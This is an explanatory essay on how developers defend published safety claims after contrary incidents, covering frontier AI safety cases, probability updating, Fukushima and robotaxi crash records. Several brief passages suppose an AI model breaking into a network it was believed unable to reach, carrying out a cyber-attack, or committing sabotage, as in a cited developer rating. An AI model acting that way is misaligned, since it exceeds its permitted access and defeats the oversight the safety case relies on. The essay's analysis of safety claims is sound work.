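# How AI developers respond when incidents contradict their published risk estimates and safety cases

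## Safety cases, risk estimates and what an incident can show

AI developers publish claims about how safe their systems are. A robotaxi operator reports its crashes per million miles. A developer of language models releases test results with each new model, and sometimes an estimate of how likely the model is to contribute to a catastrophe. An incident may later seem to contradict the claim, such as when a car injures a pedestrian or a model breaks into a computer system that its developer believed it could not reach. The developer may then withdraw the claim, revise it, or argue that it still stands, and outsiders have to judge whether that response is a good one.

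Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from engineers in older dangerous industries, who faced it first. Their central term, the safety case, means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The claim, which the paper calls the objective, is the level of safety the system is said to reach. The evidence includes test results and expert reviews. The argument is the reasoning for why that evidence is enough to establish the claim. The operating context, or scope, is the set of conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the system and with which safeguards. The developer has the burden of proof, so reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

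Buhl and colleagues sketch an example safety case for a language model open to anyone with a free online account. The claim is that the model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The argument is that the model could not do such harm even if it tried, because it lacks specific dangerous abilities, called "red lines". The evidence includes the developer's own tests and reports from outsiders who tried to provoke harmful behaviour. The scope allows for one year of expected improvement, after which the developer must write a new case. They offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not vouch for its soundness.

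### From British reactors to frontier AI

Accidents drove most of the early history of safety cases. The 1957 Windscale fire at a British plutonium plant led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and its nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the same industry. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) recounts that a new Act that year required every nuclear plant to hold a licence, and that a standard licence condition obliges the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case. Chemical plants came next, after an explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 people in 1974 and a disaster at Seveso in Italy in 1976 prompted a European directive. Britain's offshore oil industry adopted safety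 cases only after the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 men in 1988.

Part of the change was that companies, which had followed design rules written by the state, now had to work out for themselves what could go wrong. Under a safety case regime, a company argues that its controls are good enough and submits the argument to a regulator who can stop the activity. Once the regulator accepts the case, departing from it is an offence. Wilkinson, who worked in offshore regulation, lists a competent and independent regulator among the features such regimes need to work.

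Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, into their own safety policies. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, made them a research programme in 2024. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering and law, think that much was lost when AI developers adopted the idea. In their field, a safety case begins with the design and lasts until the system is retired. The AI versions mostly appear at release, and contain little more than testers' reports that they looked for dangerous behaviour and did not find enough to stop the release. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", a document that approves a decision without scrutinising it.

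In *Safety cases*, its guide for inspectors, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) asks operators to identify areas of significant optimism, uncertainty or weakness in their own safety cases. Licence conditions also require operators to review the cases periodically. If an accident happens, others can check it against the weak points the operator listed in advance. An AI developer that listed none can claim afterwards that the weak point was obvious all along or that nobody could have foreseen it.

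### Which published claims an incident can contradict

Few AI developers publish a complete safety case. They make safety claims in several forms, and what a single incident shows about a claim depends on its form. The examples in this table are invented.

| Form of claim | Example | Effect of one incident |
|---|---|---|
| Crash rate | One injury crash per two million miles | Adds one to the count; contradicts the figure only if the operator had left the crash out |
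| Test pass rate | The model refused 99% of dangerous requests in a test | Leaves the test result intact; raises doubt about whether the test resembles real use |
| Capability threshold | The model cannot break into a well-defended network unaided | Contradicts the claim outright if the model does it |
| Graded word | The risk is very low | Contradicts nothing until someone attaches a number |
| Structured argument | The model is safe to test because it cannot reach the internet | Can contradict a premise outright and leave the conclusion without support |

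A single occurrence refutes a claim that something cannot happen, but a claim about how often it happens can be consistent with many occurrences. A model that refuses 99% of dangerous requests will comply with about 10,000 out of a million, so a single published example of compliance is to be expected at that rate. A fleet with one injury crash per two million miles should have about ten in 20 million miles, and an eleventh would not show that the estimate was wrong. Disputes in such cases are usually about whether the test conditions, or the easy streets where the company collected its figures, resemble the conditions in which the harm occurred.

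A claim that a model is below a capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which a developer promises stronger safeguards or a halt) seems much easier for an incident to disprove, because the claim is false if the model displays the ability. In practice, the developer can still dispute whether the incident met the threshold's definition, and each added condition in the definition gives the developer more to dispute. For example, the developer might argue that the network was not "well-defended", or that the model was not "unaided" because a person had set up its tools.

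Structured arguments are the most interesting case because an incident can disprove one of their steps without disproving the conclusion. Suppose that the model in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues crosses one of its red lines and carries out a serious cyber-attack in which nobody dies. The attack doesn't refute the headline claim, which is about events with 1,000 deaths. But the developer believed that claim because the model was supposed to lack such abilities, and the attack shows that it has them. A developer who then points out that no catastrophe occurred is defending the conclusion after losing the argument for it. Readers can see this only if they were given the argument as well as the conclusion.

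### What one accident does to a probability

If an assessor puts the chance of an accident at one in 10,000 years and an accident happens in the first year, the estimate could still be correct, because an event that unlikely can happen in any year. Downer (2013), in *Disowning Fukushima*, a study of how nuclear experts kept their credibility after the 2011 meltdowns in Japan, compares this to a coin that lands heads a thousand times in a row. A perfectly balanced coin could do that, but people would need exceptionally good proof of its balance to keep believing it was balanced. He notes that we should have less confidence in an assessment after an accident, even if the assessment is correct.

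Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the general argument. The author of a risk report can only supply the probability of a catastrophe on the condition that the report's own reasoning is sound. A reader wants the probability of the catastrophe, full stop, and that has two components. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound":

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

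A report might put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the published figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a far more likely explanation than bad luck at odds of one in a billion.

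The same reasoning shows how much one accident should change the view of a reader who was fairly confident in a safety assessment. In a hypothetical example, the reader is 95% confident that the assessment is sound, which implies one accident in 10,000 years. The reader sees a 5% chance that it is faulty and the true rate is one in 100 years. An accident then occurs within a year.

| | Assessment sound | Assessment faulty |
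|---|---|---|
| Credence before the accident | 95% | 5% |
| Chance of an accident within the year | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| The two multiplied | 0.000095 | 0.0005 |
| Credence after the accident | 16% | 84% |

The bottom row divides each product by the sum of the two, 0.000595. The accident was a hundred times more likely if the assessment was faulty, which outweighs the initial odds of 19 to 1 in the assessment's favour. The reader's estimate of the chance of an accident in the following year rises to about one in 120. A year without an accident would have changed the reader's view much less, lowering the 5% to 4.95%, and it would take about 70 such years to halve it. A developer's clean record is therefore weak evidence for a very low risk estimate, unless the record is very long.

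The result depends on the starting figures. If the prior chance of a faulty assessment is 1%, the accident raises it to about 50%; if it is 0.1%, the accident raises it to about 9%. Ord and colleagues use retractions of scientific papers to estimate a lower bound of 0.1% to 1% for the rate of serious error, since many flawed papers are never retracted. They also describe a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States that had been running for five years when two researchers found a gap in its safety argument. Buhl and colleagues describe methods for frontier AI safety cases as being at an early stage, and there seems little reason to expect these cases to have a lower error rate than published physics.

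When a result contradicts a claim, someone with very strong independent evidence for the claim may reasonably blame something else. In Downer's example, an amateur who finds that water boils at 98 degrees Celsius almost certainly has a faulty thermometer. A developer who blames an incident on unusual circumstances is making the same argument. The argument works for the boiling point of water because so many other measurements support the accepted figure.

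We can also learn more from how an accident happened than from the fact that it happened. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, cites a 1966 General Electric assessment that put the chance of catastrophic failure of its reactors at one in a million per year, because each of three major subsystems would fail only once in a hundred years. Multiplying the three probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. If a single flood or fire disabled all three subsystems, the failures would not be independent, and the one-in-a-million estimate would have no basis, however rare such events are. If the three failed separately, each for a reason the assessors had listed, bad luck would remain a plausible explanation.

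Repeated accidents can show that a risk estimate is wrong, which one accident usually cannot. Raju counts eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years, or about one in 1,900. Manufacturers of newer designs were claiming rates between one in ten million and seven in ten million. At the lower of those rates, the world's operating history should have produced about 0.0015 accidents. Newer reactors may well be safer than the ones that melted, but Raju repeated the calculation assuming that safety had improved exponentially over time and still could not reconcile the record with the claims. The count is open to dispute. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives three to five core-damage events, depending on how one counts reactors damaged together, but even three is far more than the manufacturers' rates predict.

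Robotaxis and chatbots build up a record of this kind quickly, because they cover millions of miles or hold millions of conversations. There is no comparable record for catastrophes caused by AI. Ord and colleagues suggest that observers can partly make up for this when an estimate also implies how often smaller, more common accidents should occur, because they can check the estimate against those accidents. Few AI risk estimates include such a prediction.

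### The trouble with "very low"

Many estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are given in words. Anthropic, for example, has rated the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 model "very low, but not completely negligible". A reader who wants to update such an estimate after an incident needs a number for the second row of the table above, which the wording doesn't provide.

How strongly an accident counts against an assessment depends on what "very low" means. With the faulty rate still at one in 100 and the prior at 5%, an accident within the year raises the credence that the assessment was faulty to 99.8% if "very low" means one in a million per year, and to 84%, as before, if it means one in 10,000. If it means one in 100, the accident is equally likely whether the assessment is sound or faulty, so the credence stays at 5%. The developer can choose among these readings after the accident.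 "Very low" also doesn't specify the period it covers (a year, or the months until the next model) or which events count.

Still, developers have some reason to describe risk in words. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which discusses risk decisions about AI, points out that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and that assessors have to derive them from experts' qualitative judgement. A figure such as 0.003% would imply knowledge that nobody has. A range avoids both the vagueness of words and the false precision of a single figure. If a developer defined "very low" as between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 per year, an accident in the example would raise the credence that the assessment was faulty to between 34% and 84%. That range is wide, but the developer could not reply that nothing had changed.

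When an incident contradicts a developer's claims, the developer can respond in three broad ways, within which Downer distinguishes four defences. It can deny that anything the assessment covered has failed, so there is no accident to enter in the calculation. It can reframe the failure, attributing it to freak conditions or to people who broke the rules, and hold that the assessment or others like it are still sound. Or it can admit the failure and declare it resolved, with a repaired system and a new assessment. Any of these responses can be true. Admission is the most candid, but readers still have to judge how likely the new assessment is to be faulty, and the failure of the old one is evidence about that.

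## Nuclear power: how risk assessments survived Fukushima

Downer identified his four defences by reading what experts, officials and journalists wrote after the Fukushima accident. On 11 March 2011 the largest earthquake in Japan's recorded history, according to the American Nuclear Society, set off a tsunami that hit the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The Asia-Pacific Journal's *Nuclear Energy and Risk* (2012) puts the wave at 15 metres. The operator, TEPCO, had prepared for a 5.7-metre wave. The plant lost the power it needed for cooling, and three reactors melted down. Staff borrowed flashlights from nearby homes to read the gauges, and their emergency plans had no instructions for cooling the core with seawater.

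Nuclear authorities had promised for decades that Japanese reactors were safe. Germany and Japan turned against nuclear power after the Fukushima accident, but most other countries with reactors did not. The number of reactors proposed, planned or under construction worldwide rose from 547 before the accident to 558 a year later. Downer argues that people still trusted the risk calculations because public accounts of the accident gave the experts ways to "disown" it.

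### How regulators came to rely on probabilities

In the 1950s, American regulators studied how much damage a reactor accident could do. The results threatened the political case for nuclear power. According to the histories that Downer draws on, regulators then turned to the likelihood of accidents, because if an accident was too improbable to matter, they would not have to discuss its consequences. A former safety director of British Nuclear Fuels said that "once an accident becomes inconceivable, as far as I am concerned it is impossible".

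The key document was WASH-1400, a reactor safety study that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975. Its method, probabilistic risk assessment, starts from a list of events that could begin an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut. Analysts estimate how often each event happens and how likely the safety systems are to fail when it does. They then add up the results:

core damage frequency = sum over all listed events of (frequency of the event × chance that the safety systems fail, given the event)

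The failure rates come from data on generic parts, such as pumps and valves, so analysts can estimate the likelihood of an accident that has never happened.

A hypothetical plant loses outside power once in ten years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, the plant loses all power once in 100,000 years (0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001). Now suppose a flood, expected once in 1,000 years, would cut the outside power and disable both generators. The plant would then lose all power about once in 990 years. Analysts who omitted the flood would underestimate the risk by a factor of about a hundred, even if every figure they used was correct.

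Critics saw this problem early. Brookhaven National Laboratory, the regulators' preferred contractor for the WASH-1400 reactor safety study, said it would be "charlatanism" to predict probabilities from so little data. The regulators eventually replaced Brookhaven. In 1978, a review group sponsored by the NRC said it was "conceptually impossible" for the lists of accident sequences to be complete. The NRC conceded that the study's estimate of overall risk was unreliable.

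But it kept the method, and its later studies rested on the same premise. Engineers still discussed the limits of the calculations among themselves, while the NRC's 2004 public communication guidelines advised staff to avoid phrases such as "I cannot guarantee". Japan's nuclear regulator also adopted a probabilistic approach. A month before the tsunami, it extended Fukushima Daiichi's operating licence by ten years.

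### Claimed and observed accident rates

Before 2011, an often-cited figure for the chance of a severe accident at a working reactor was one in 100,000 years. The NRC estimated about one in 10,000 for Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with the same type of containment as Fukushima. The French manufacturer Areva claimed one in 1.6 million years for its new EPR design and called the probability of a core melt "infinitesimal".

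The observed accident rate is much higher. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) cites a range of one accident in 1,300 to one in 3,600 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Counts differ in whether they treat Fukushima as one accident or three, and whether they include partial core damage, experimental reactors or the fire at the Windscale plutonium plant.

In an article reprinted by The Asia-Pacific Journal, the physicist M.V. Ramana counts five severe accidents at commercial reactors. IMechE, the British mechanical engineers' institution, published a figure based on three accidents before Fukushima. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, by the World Nuclear Association, an industry group, also counts three, in over 20,000 reactor-years. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten core melts but argues that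 the risk is much lower now, since most of the melts happened in the industry's early years and many were at research reactors.

| Source | Accidents counted | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Ramana, in The Asia-Pacific Journal | Five, with Fukushima as three | 1 in 3,000 |
| Ramana, with a wider definition of core damage | More than five | Up to 1 in 1,400 |
| Visualizing Energy | Ten core melts, including research reactors | 1 in 1,900 |
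| IMechE | Windscale, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl | 1 in 4,600 |
| World Nuclear Association | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima as one | About 1 in 6,700 (its accidents divided by its reactor-years) |

Even a count that favours the industry, three accidents in the roughly 15,000 reactor-years up to 2011, contradicts the figure of one accident per 100,000 reactor-years. At that rate, we should expect 0.15 accidents over the period, and the chance of three or more would be about one in 2,000. At one per 10,000 reactor-years, we should expect 1.5 accidents, and the chance of three or more would be about one in five.

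The second rate is a safety goal that most regulators have endorsed, and the record is compatible with it if Fukushima is counted as one accident. *What I think about when I think about Fukushima* (2013), an essay by a mathematician with 30 years' experience in risk analysis, explains that if the 438 reactors that existed in 2011 met this goal, people should expect two or three core damage accidents somewhere in the world during their lifetimes, which hardly anyone was telling the public.

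The old accidents are a reason to doubt the method that produced Areva's figure, but they cannot directly refute the figure, because no EPR was operating yet.

### Four ways to disown an accident

| Defence | What the defender claims | Type of response |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive | The assessment did not fail | Denial |
| Relevance | This assessment failed, but it was untypical of others | Reframing |
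| Compliance | The assessment was sound, but people broke the rules | Reframing |
| Redemption | The assessment was flawed, and experts have fixed it | Admitted but resolved |

People often combine these, although the first and last don't fit together: an assessment that did not fail needs no repair.

### "Beyond design basis"

The interpretive defence relies on "failure" having more than one meaning. Engineers expect valves to break, and they build containment structures so that a serious fault inside a reactor does not harm people outside. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American plant, severely damaged the core, but the containment kept the radiation in. The accident therefore supports a claim that the containment would work, even though it contradicts a claim that the core would not melt.

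Fukushima released a large amount of radiation, so its defenders appealed to the design basis, the conditions that engineers designed the plant to withstand and assessed it against. If the design basis includes floods of up to ten metres and a 20-metre flood destroys the plant, the engineers can reply that they never claimed it would survive such a flood. The American Nuclear Society wrote that Fukushima "could actually be considered a 'success' given the scale of this natural disaster". Sir David King, the British government's former chief scientific adviser, said that all the nuclear plants hit by the tsunami had "acted as they were meant to".

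Downer accepts that this excuses many of the people who designed and built the plant, since they worked to the specifications they were given. But it does not excuse the assessment, because choosing the design basis was part of the assessment. The design basis supports only the claim that the plant will survive if no wave exceeds a certain height, but the public heard that a meltdown was extremely unlikely. To infer the second claim from the first, an assessor has to know how often higher waves occur.

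*In the Shadow of Tomioka* (Downer, 2014) reports that a tsunami similar to the one that hit Fukushima had struck the area in 869, and that geological data suggested one came about every thousand years. If such a wave would almost always overwhelm the plant, the risk of a meltdown from tsunamis alone was roughly one in 1,000 per year, a hundred times the often-cited figure for all causes combined.

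Even Collins (2022), who spent his career in the nuclear industry and wrote *Is Nuclear Power Safe?* as a rebuttal of Downer, calls the appeal to design basis "just semantics". Such an appeal is more reasonable when the operator has said how often to expect events that exceed the design basis. Collins describes the 1975 collapse of the Banqiao dam and others in China, which killed an estimated 230,000 people. A state-controlled newspaper maintained that engineers had designed the dam for a once-in-1,000-years flood and that a once-in-2,000-years flood had struck it. Anyone who knew that design basis could work out that there was about a 5% chance of a worse flood within 50 years. People living below the dam might have objected to that risk, but the disaster did not show the estimate to be wrong.

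### Old reactors, Japanese regulators and broken rules

People who use the relevance defence concede that an assessment failed but deny that the failure matters elsewhere. George Monbiot, a columnist for the *Guardian*, called Fukushima "a crappy old plant with inadequate safety features". Other commentators blamed Japan, where the nuclear regulator answered to a ministry that also promoted nuclear power. These differences were real, and Fukushima Daini, a newer plant nearby, survived the tsunami.

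Downer replies that the reactor's age does not excuse the people who kept approving it. Successive regulators had reassessed reactors of this type with updated methods and declared them safe. The design was American, from General Electric, and 23 plants in the United States still used it. American designers had underestimated earthquakes too. In August 2011, an earthquake in Virginia exceeded what the designers of the North Anna nuclear plant had allowed for.

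He also cites earlier uses of the same defence. Soviet experts said that an accident like Three Mile Island could never happen in the Soviet Union. In 1983 the head of safety at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wrote that a serious loss-of-coolant accident was "practically impossible" in the type of reactor used at Chernobyl. After Chernobyl exploded in 1986, Western officials called it "a Soviet accident, not a nuclear accident".

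Downer makes perhaps his best argument against the relevance defence in a footnote to his aviation paper. If an accident at one reactor is irrelevant to others because the designs differ, then so are that reactor's years without an accident. The industry therefore can't cite thousands of safe reactor-years as evidence for its reactors in general and exclude the reactors that melted down.

Downer takes the compliance defence more seriously. Every assessment assumes that people will follow certain rules, such as maintaining the equipment properly, and at Fukushima some people clearly had not. TEPCO had admitted years earlier to covering up cracks in reactor components, and an inquiry for Japan's parliament called the accident "man-made".

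His first objection is that assessors who expect everyone to follow the rules are making a mistake, much like assessors who expect too few earthquakes. The mistake matters more as the claimed risk gets smaller. Suppose that each year there is a one-in-1,000 chance that operators neglect a vital check, and that such neglect has a one-in-ten chance of causing a meltdown. The annual risk of a meltdown from neglect alone is then one in 10,000. That is small compared with a claimed annual risk of one in 100, but ten times a claimed risk of one in 100,000.

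Downer's second objection is that no set of rules covers every situation, so even obedient operators have to improvise. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island blamed the operators, but the sociologist Brian Wynne argued that they had responded rationally to ambiguous rules and information. Investigators who call an action a violation may be relying on knowledge that nobody in the control room had.

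### Found and fixed

After Fukushima, the NRC admitted that its assessments "do not adequately weigh the risk" of threats to emergency generators, and began revising how it treated floods. The European Union said it would reassess all its plants, and the IAEA announced a five-point plan. These responses are examples of the redemption defence, and Downer agrees that assessments improve when experts learn from accidents.

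His objection is that nobody knows by how much. Correcting a known error does not reveal the others. Error margins are little help, because they cover only the quantities analysts thought of, and an event they left out can make the result wrong by orders of magnitude. Regulators who had just corrected their tsunami estimates still had to worry about dams, for example. The person who led a 2011 NRC report on flooding claimed that the Oconee plant in South Carolina was almost certain to melt down if the dam upstream failed. He put the chance of the dam failing at hundreds of times that of the tsunami that hit Japan.

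Downer also doubts that all the promised reforms took place. In February 2012 the NRC licensed two new reactors in Georgia without a binding commitment to make the changes that might result from its Fukushima review. The NRC's chairman voted against the licences for that reason.

### Holding on to a theory

Downer does not think experts should abandon a method after one bad result. Scientists often keep a theory despite contrary evidence, and they can be right to, as the faulty thermometer in his boiling-water example shows. He remarks that Newton did not give up his theory of gravity when he couldn't explain how birds fly. The philosopher Karl Popper famously argued that scientists should discard theories that experience disproves, but his critics pointed out that no disproof is ever conclusive.

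But Downer thinks Popper had a point, since science has advanced partly because people eventually gave up theories they cherished. Someone who can always find an untypical reactor, a negligent operator or a recent repair will never have to conclude that the method is at fault. Downer asks whether a nuclear war would have refuted the theory of deterrence or shown only that it needed refinement. He doesn't say how many accidents should be enough. Separating a justified repair from an excuse requires more specific tests than his four categories provide.

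### The replies to Downer

*Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012), Acton and Hibbs's report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that the accident resulted from organisational errors that others could correct. It concluded that the accident "does not reveal a previously unknown fatal flaw associated with nuclear power". Downer answers by comparing accidents to crimes. Any particular crime might have been avoidable, he argues, but nobody infers from this that crime can be eliminated.

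If Acton and Hibbs are right, the existing methods would have been enough to identify the tsunami risk, and the fault lay with the people who applied them. This would encourage a regulator, but it is much less help to someone reading a published estimate of one in 100,000 years. That reader cannot tell from the number whether the assessors did their work properly, and so has to add the risk that their argument is flawed, as in the formula from Ord and colleagues.

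Collins thinks Downer is unfair to engineers. He says that every engineering failure is a failure of the design basis, and that more than 200 notable dams and reservoirs failed between 2000 and 2009. People responded by building better dams. After Fukushima, European authorities carried out stress tests, and Britain's nuclear industry acquired mobile pumps and generators for emergencies. Collins asks why Downer classes such improvements as "defences", as though they were excuses. The complaint seems reasonable, but Downer is criticising people's confidence in the next assessment, and mobile pumps don't show that that assessment is complete.

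Collins and Downer hold surprisingly similar views on the limits of risk calculation. Collins agrees that nobody can calculate a risk as low as one in a million per year, because nobody can list every scenario. He guesses that the limit is around one in 10,000. He defends probabilistic assessment as a way to find dangerous sequences of events and to decide, for instance, how many pumps a plant needs, neither of which requires the overall figure to be right.

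Risk assessments are also used to compare designs. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) compared core damage frequencies to show how reactors had improved from the first generation to the third. Such comparisons can be informative even when the absolute figures are wrong, but they may exaggerate the improvement. Suppose that analysts give an old design a risk of one in 10,000 per year and a new one a risk of one in a million, and that both share a hazard of one in 10,000 that the analysts left out. The true risks are then about one in 5,000 and one in 9,900, so the new design is about twice as safe as the old one, rather than a hundred times as safe. If the new design also has hazards of its own that the analysts left out, it may be no safer than the old one.

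The best empirical evidence against Downer comes from near misses. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues estimated core damage frequency from incidents that could have led to core damage, mainly at second-generation Western reactors. They found major improvements since Three Mile Island, and a recent frequency close to the figures in current risk assessments. They acknowledge that probabilistic assessment is poor at measuring absolute overall risk. Their method uses parts of probabilistic assessment, so the agreement is not a fully independent check. Still, it is evidence that the older accident record overstates the present risk at these reactors.

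### Why airliners are different

Aviation looks like a counterexample to Downer's argument. American regulators expect each safety-critical system on an airliner to run for an average of a billion hours before it fails. Testing a single system for that long would take more than 114,000 years, so manufacturers combine test results with calculations about backup systems, much as reactor assessors do. Airliners are about as reliable as these calculations predict.

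Downer argues that the predictions are accurate because of long experience with similar aircraft, not because of these calculations. Airlines have flown thousands of very similar aircraft almost continuously for decades, and new models differ only slightly from old ones. Regulators check that the changes are harmless and then assume that the new aircraft will perform like its predecessors. Manufacturers waited for decades of military experience before using electronic flight controls in airliners. They also learn from detailed crash investigations. After two Comet airliners broke up in 1953 and 1954, investigators traced the fault to stress at the corners of the square windows, which earlier pressure tests had missed, and airliners have had rounded windows ever since.

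Concorde departed from this tradition. Its speed required new wings, alloys and landing gear, so regulators could not rely much on the record of other aircraft. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in 27 years. The single fatal crash, in 2000, gave it an accident rate about ten times that of conventional airliners.

Reactors are more like Concorde. Only about 400 existed in 2011. They were of several fundamentally different types, and builders adapt even reactors of the same type to local conditions. Downer calculates that even if all 400 had run without an accident since the nuclear age began, their record would be about ten times too short to demonstrate the reliability regulators require.

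The aviation paper states Downer's position more precisely than *Disowning Fukushima* does. Experts can justify an estimate of a very low accident rate if they have a long service record and a design that has barely changed. AI developers may have extensive service records but very little design stability. Millions of people can use a language model within weeks, but the developer may replace it within months, and the old model's record is then only weak evidence about the new one.

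## Cruise and Waymo: crash statistics after a serious crash

Two American robotaxi companies, Cruise and Waymo, used their service records to claim that their cars crash less often than human drivers do. Both then had to explain incidents that seemed to count against the claim.

### Cruise's first million miles

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), published its safety record in 2023, after its cars had driven a million miles with nobody at the wheel. According to IoT World Today's *GM's Cruise Reveals Its Driverless Safety Record*, the company claimed that its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in a comparable environment, 92% fewer in which its car was the main cause, and 73% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury.

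Companies usually compared themselves with a national average for human drivers, which is a poor match for San Francisco. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* instead uses data from 5.6 million miles of ordinary driving by human ridehail drivers in the city. The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute collected the data with GM and Virginia Tech. The data include minor collisions that drivers never report to the police. Cruise estimated the human rate at roughly one collision per 20,000 miles, and judged from the details of each collision who had mainly caused it and whether it could have seriously injured someone.

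At that rate, human drivers would have about 50 collisions in a million miles, so Cruise, with 54% fewer, had about 23. On 27 September 2023, Cruise's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* (2023) raised the three figures to 65%, 94% and 74%. If Cruise's count stayed the same, the human rate must have risen to about one collision per 15,000 miles. Allowing for chance in a count of 23, the true reduction could have been between about 47% and 78%.

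That was decent evidence that Cruise's cars had fewer collisions, but almost no evidence about serious injuries. Waymo's later benchmark for San Francisco implies that human drivers have about 0.4 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so most human drivers covering that distance would have had none either.

### The crash of 2 October 2023

Five days after Cruise revised its figures, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. Cruise said the robotaxi could not avoid hitting her. The robotaxi's software then classified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath.

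Cruise could plausibly have defended the initial collision by arguing that a human driver would have hit the pedestrian too. The dragging was a separate fault in how the car behaved after a crash, and regulators had trouble finding out about it. Cruise employees played, or tried to play, a 45-second video of the event in meetings with officials, but Electrek (2024) reports that connection problems cut off part of it. The employees didn't mention the dragging aloud, according to a review quoted in ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. The company also didn't correct its public account when the full facts emerged. It did describe the dragging in its 30-day report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, as the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out.

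About three weeks after the crash, California suspended Cruise's permit to operate without human drivers. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded to a collision. Its recall filing estimated that without the change, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of such a crash in the first million miles was at most one in ten.

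Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct. The lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and examined over 200,000 documents (Rogerson, 2024, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*). They concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, but they found poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a "myopic focus" (Fortune, 2024) on the company's reputation. Smith objects that the firm's clients include both Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

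Over the next year, California's utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500, and NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 because Cruise had left the dragging out of earlier crash reports. In November Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. That admission is hard to reconcile with the Quinn Emanuel report, which described technical mishaps and bad judgement. GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding the service.

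None of this disproved the claim of 65% fewer collisions. But outsiders had depended on Cruise to report its own crashes fully, and after October they had good reason to doubt that it did.

### Waymo's crash comparison

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counts. Its latest comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo shows the 95% confidence intervals on charts. The counts and intervals below are approximations calculated from its published reductions in crash rates, treating the human rate as exact.

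| Type of crash | Waymo's count | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |

The figures for human drivers come from police records for the same areas. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury count to allow for the 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police. It leaves out freeways, where it has driven few miles. It cannot adjust for the time of day, and the figures for human drivers include drunk and distracted drivers.

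In September 2026 Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and wrote that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. Waymo was assuming that average drivers would otherwise have driven the same miles. If some passengers would have taken a taxi with a sober, attentive driver, the number would be smaller.

Independent researchers have found a similar pattern. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) tried to exclude scrapes that robotaxi companies must report but people would ignore. They read the written account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. By this standard, Waymo's crash rate up to the end of 2024 was 68% lower than that of human drivers.

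IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Overall, Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as the company's own figure. The researchers could calculate these rates only for Waymo because other companies publish little or no mileage data.

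Waymo says it uses a safety case, rather than these statistics, to decide before release whether a car is safe enough. The safety case's top-level claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo breaks this claim down into hazards, sets acceptance criteria and collects test results to show that the software meets them. It then uses the crash record to check whether the process works. This approach is sensible, but it creates a difficulty for Waymo when a car shows a specific fault. People then need to know how the fault got through the safety case, which they cannot learn from the average crash rate.

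### Why the death rate is still unsettled

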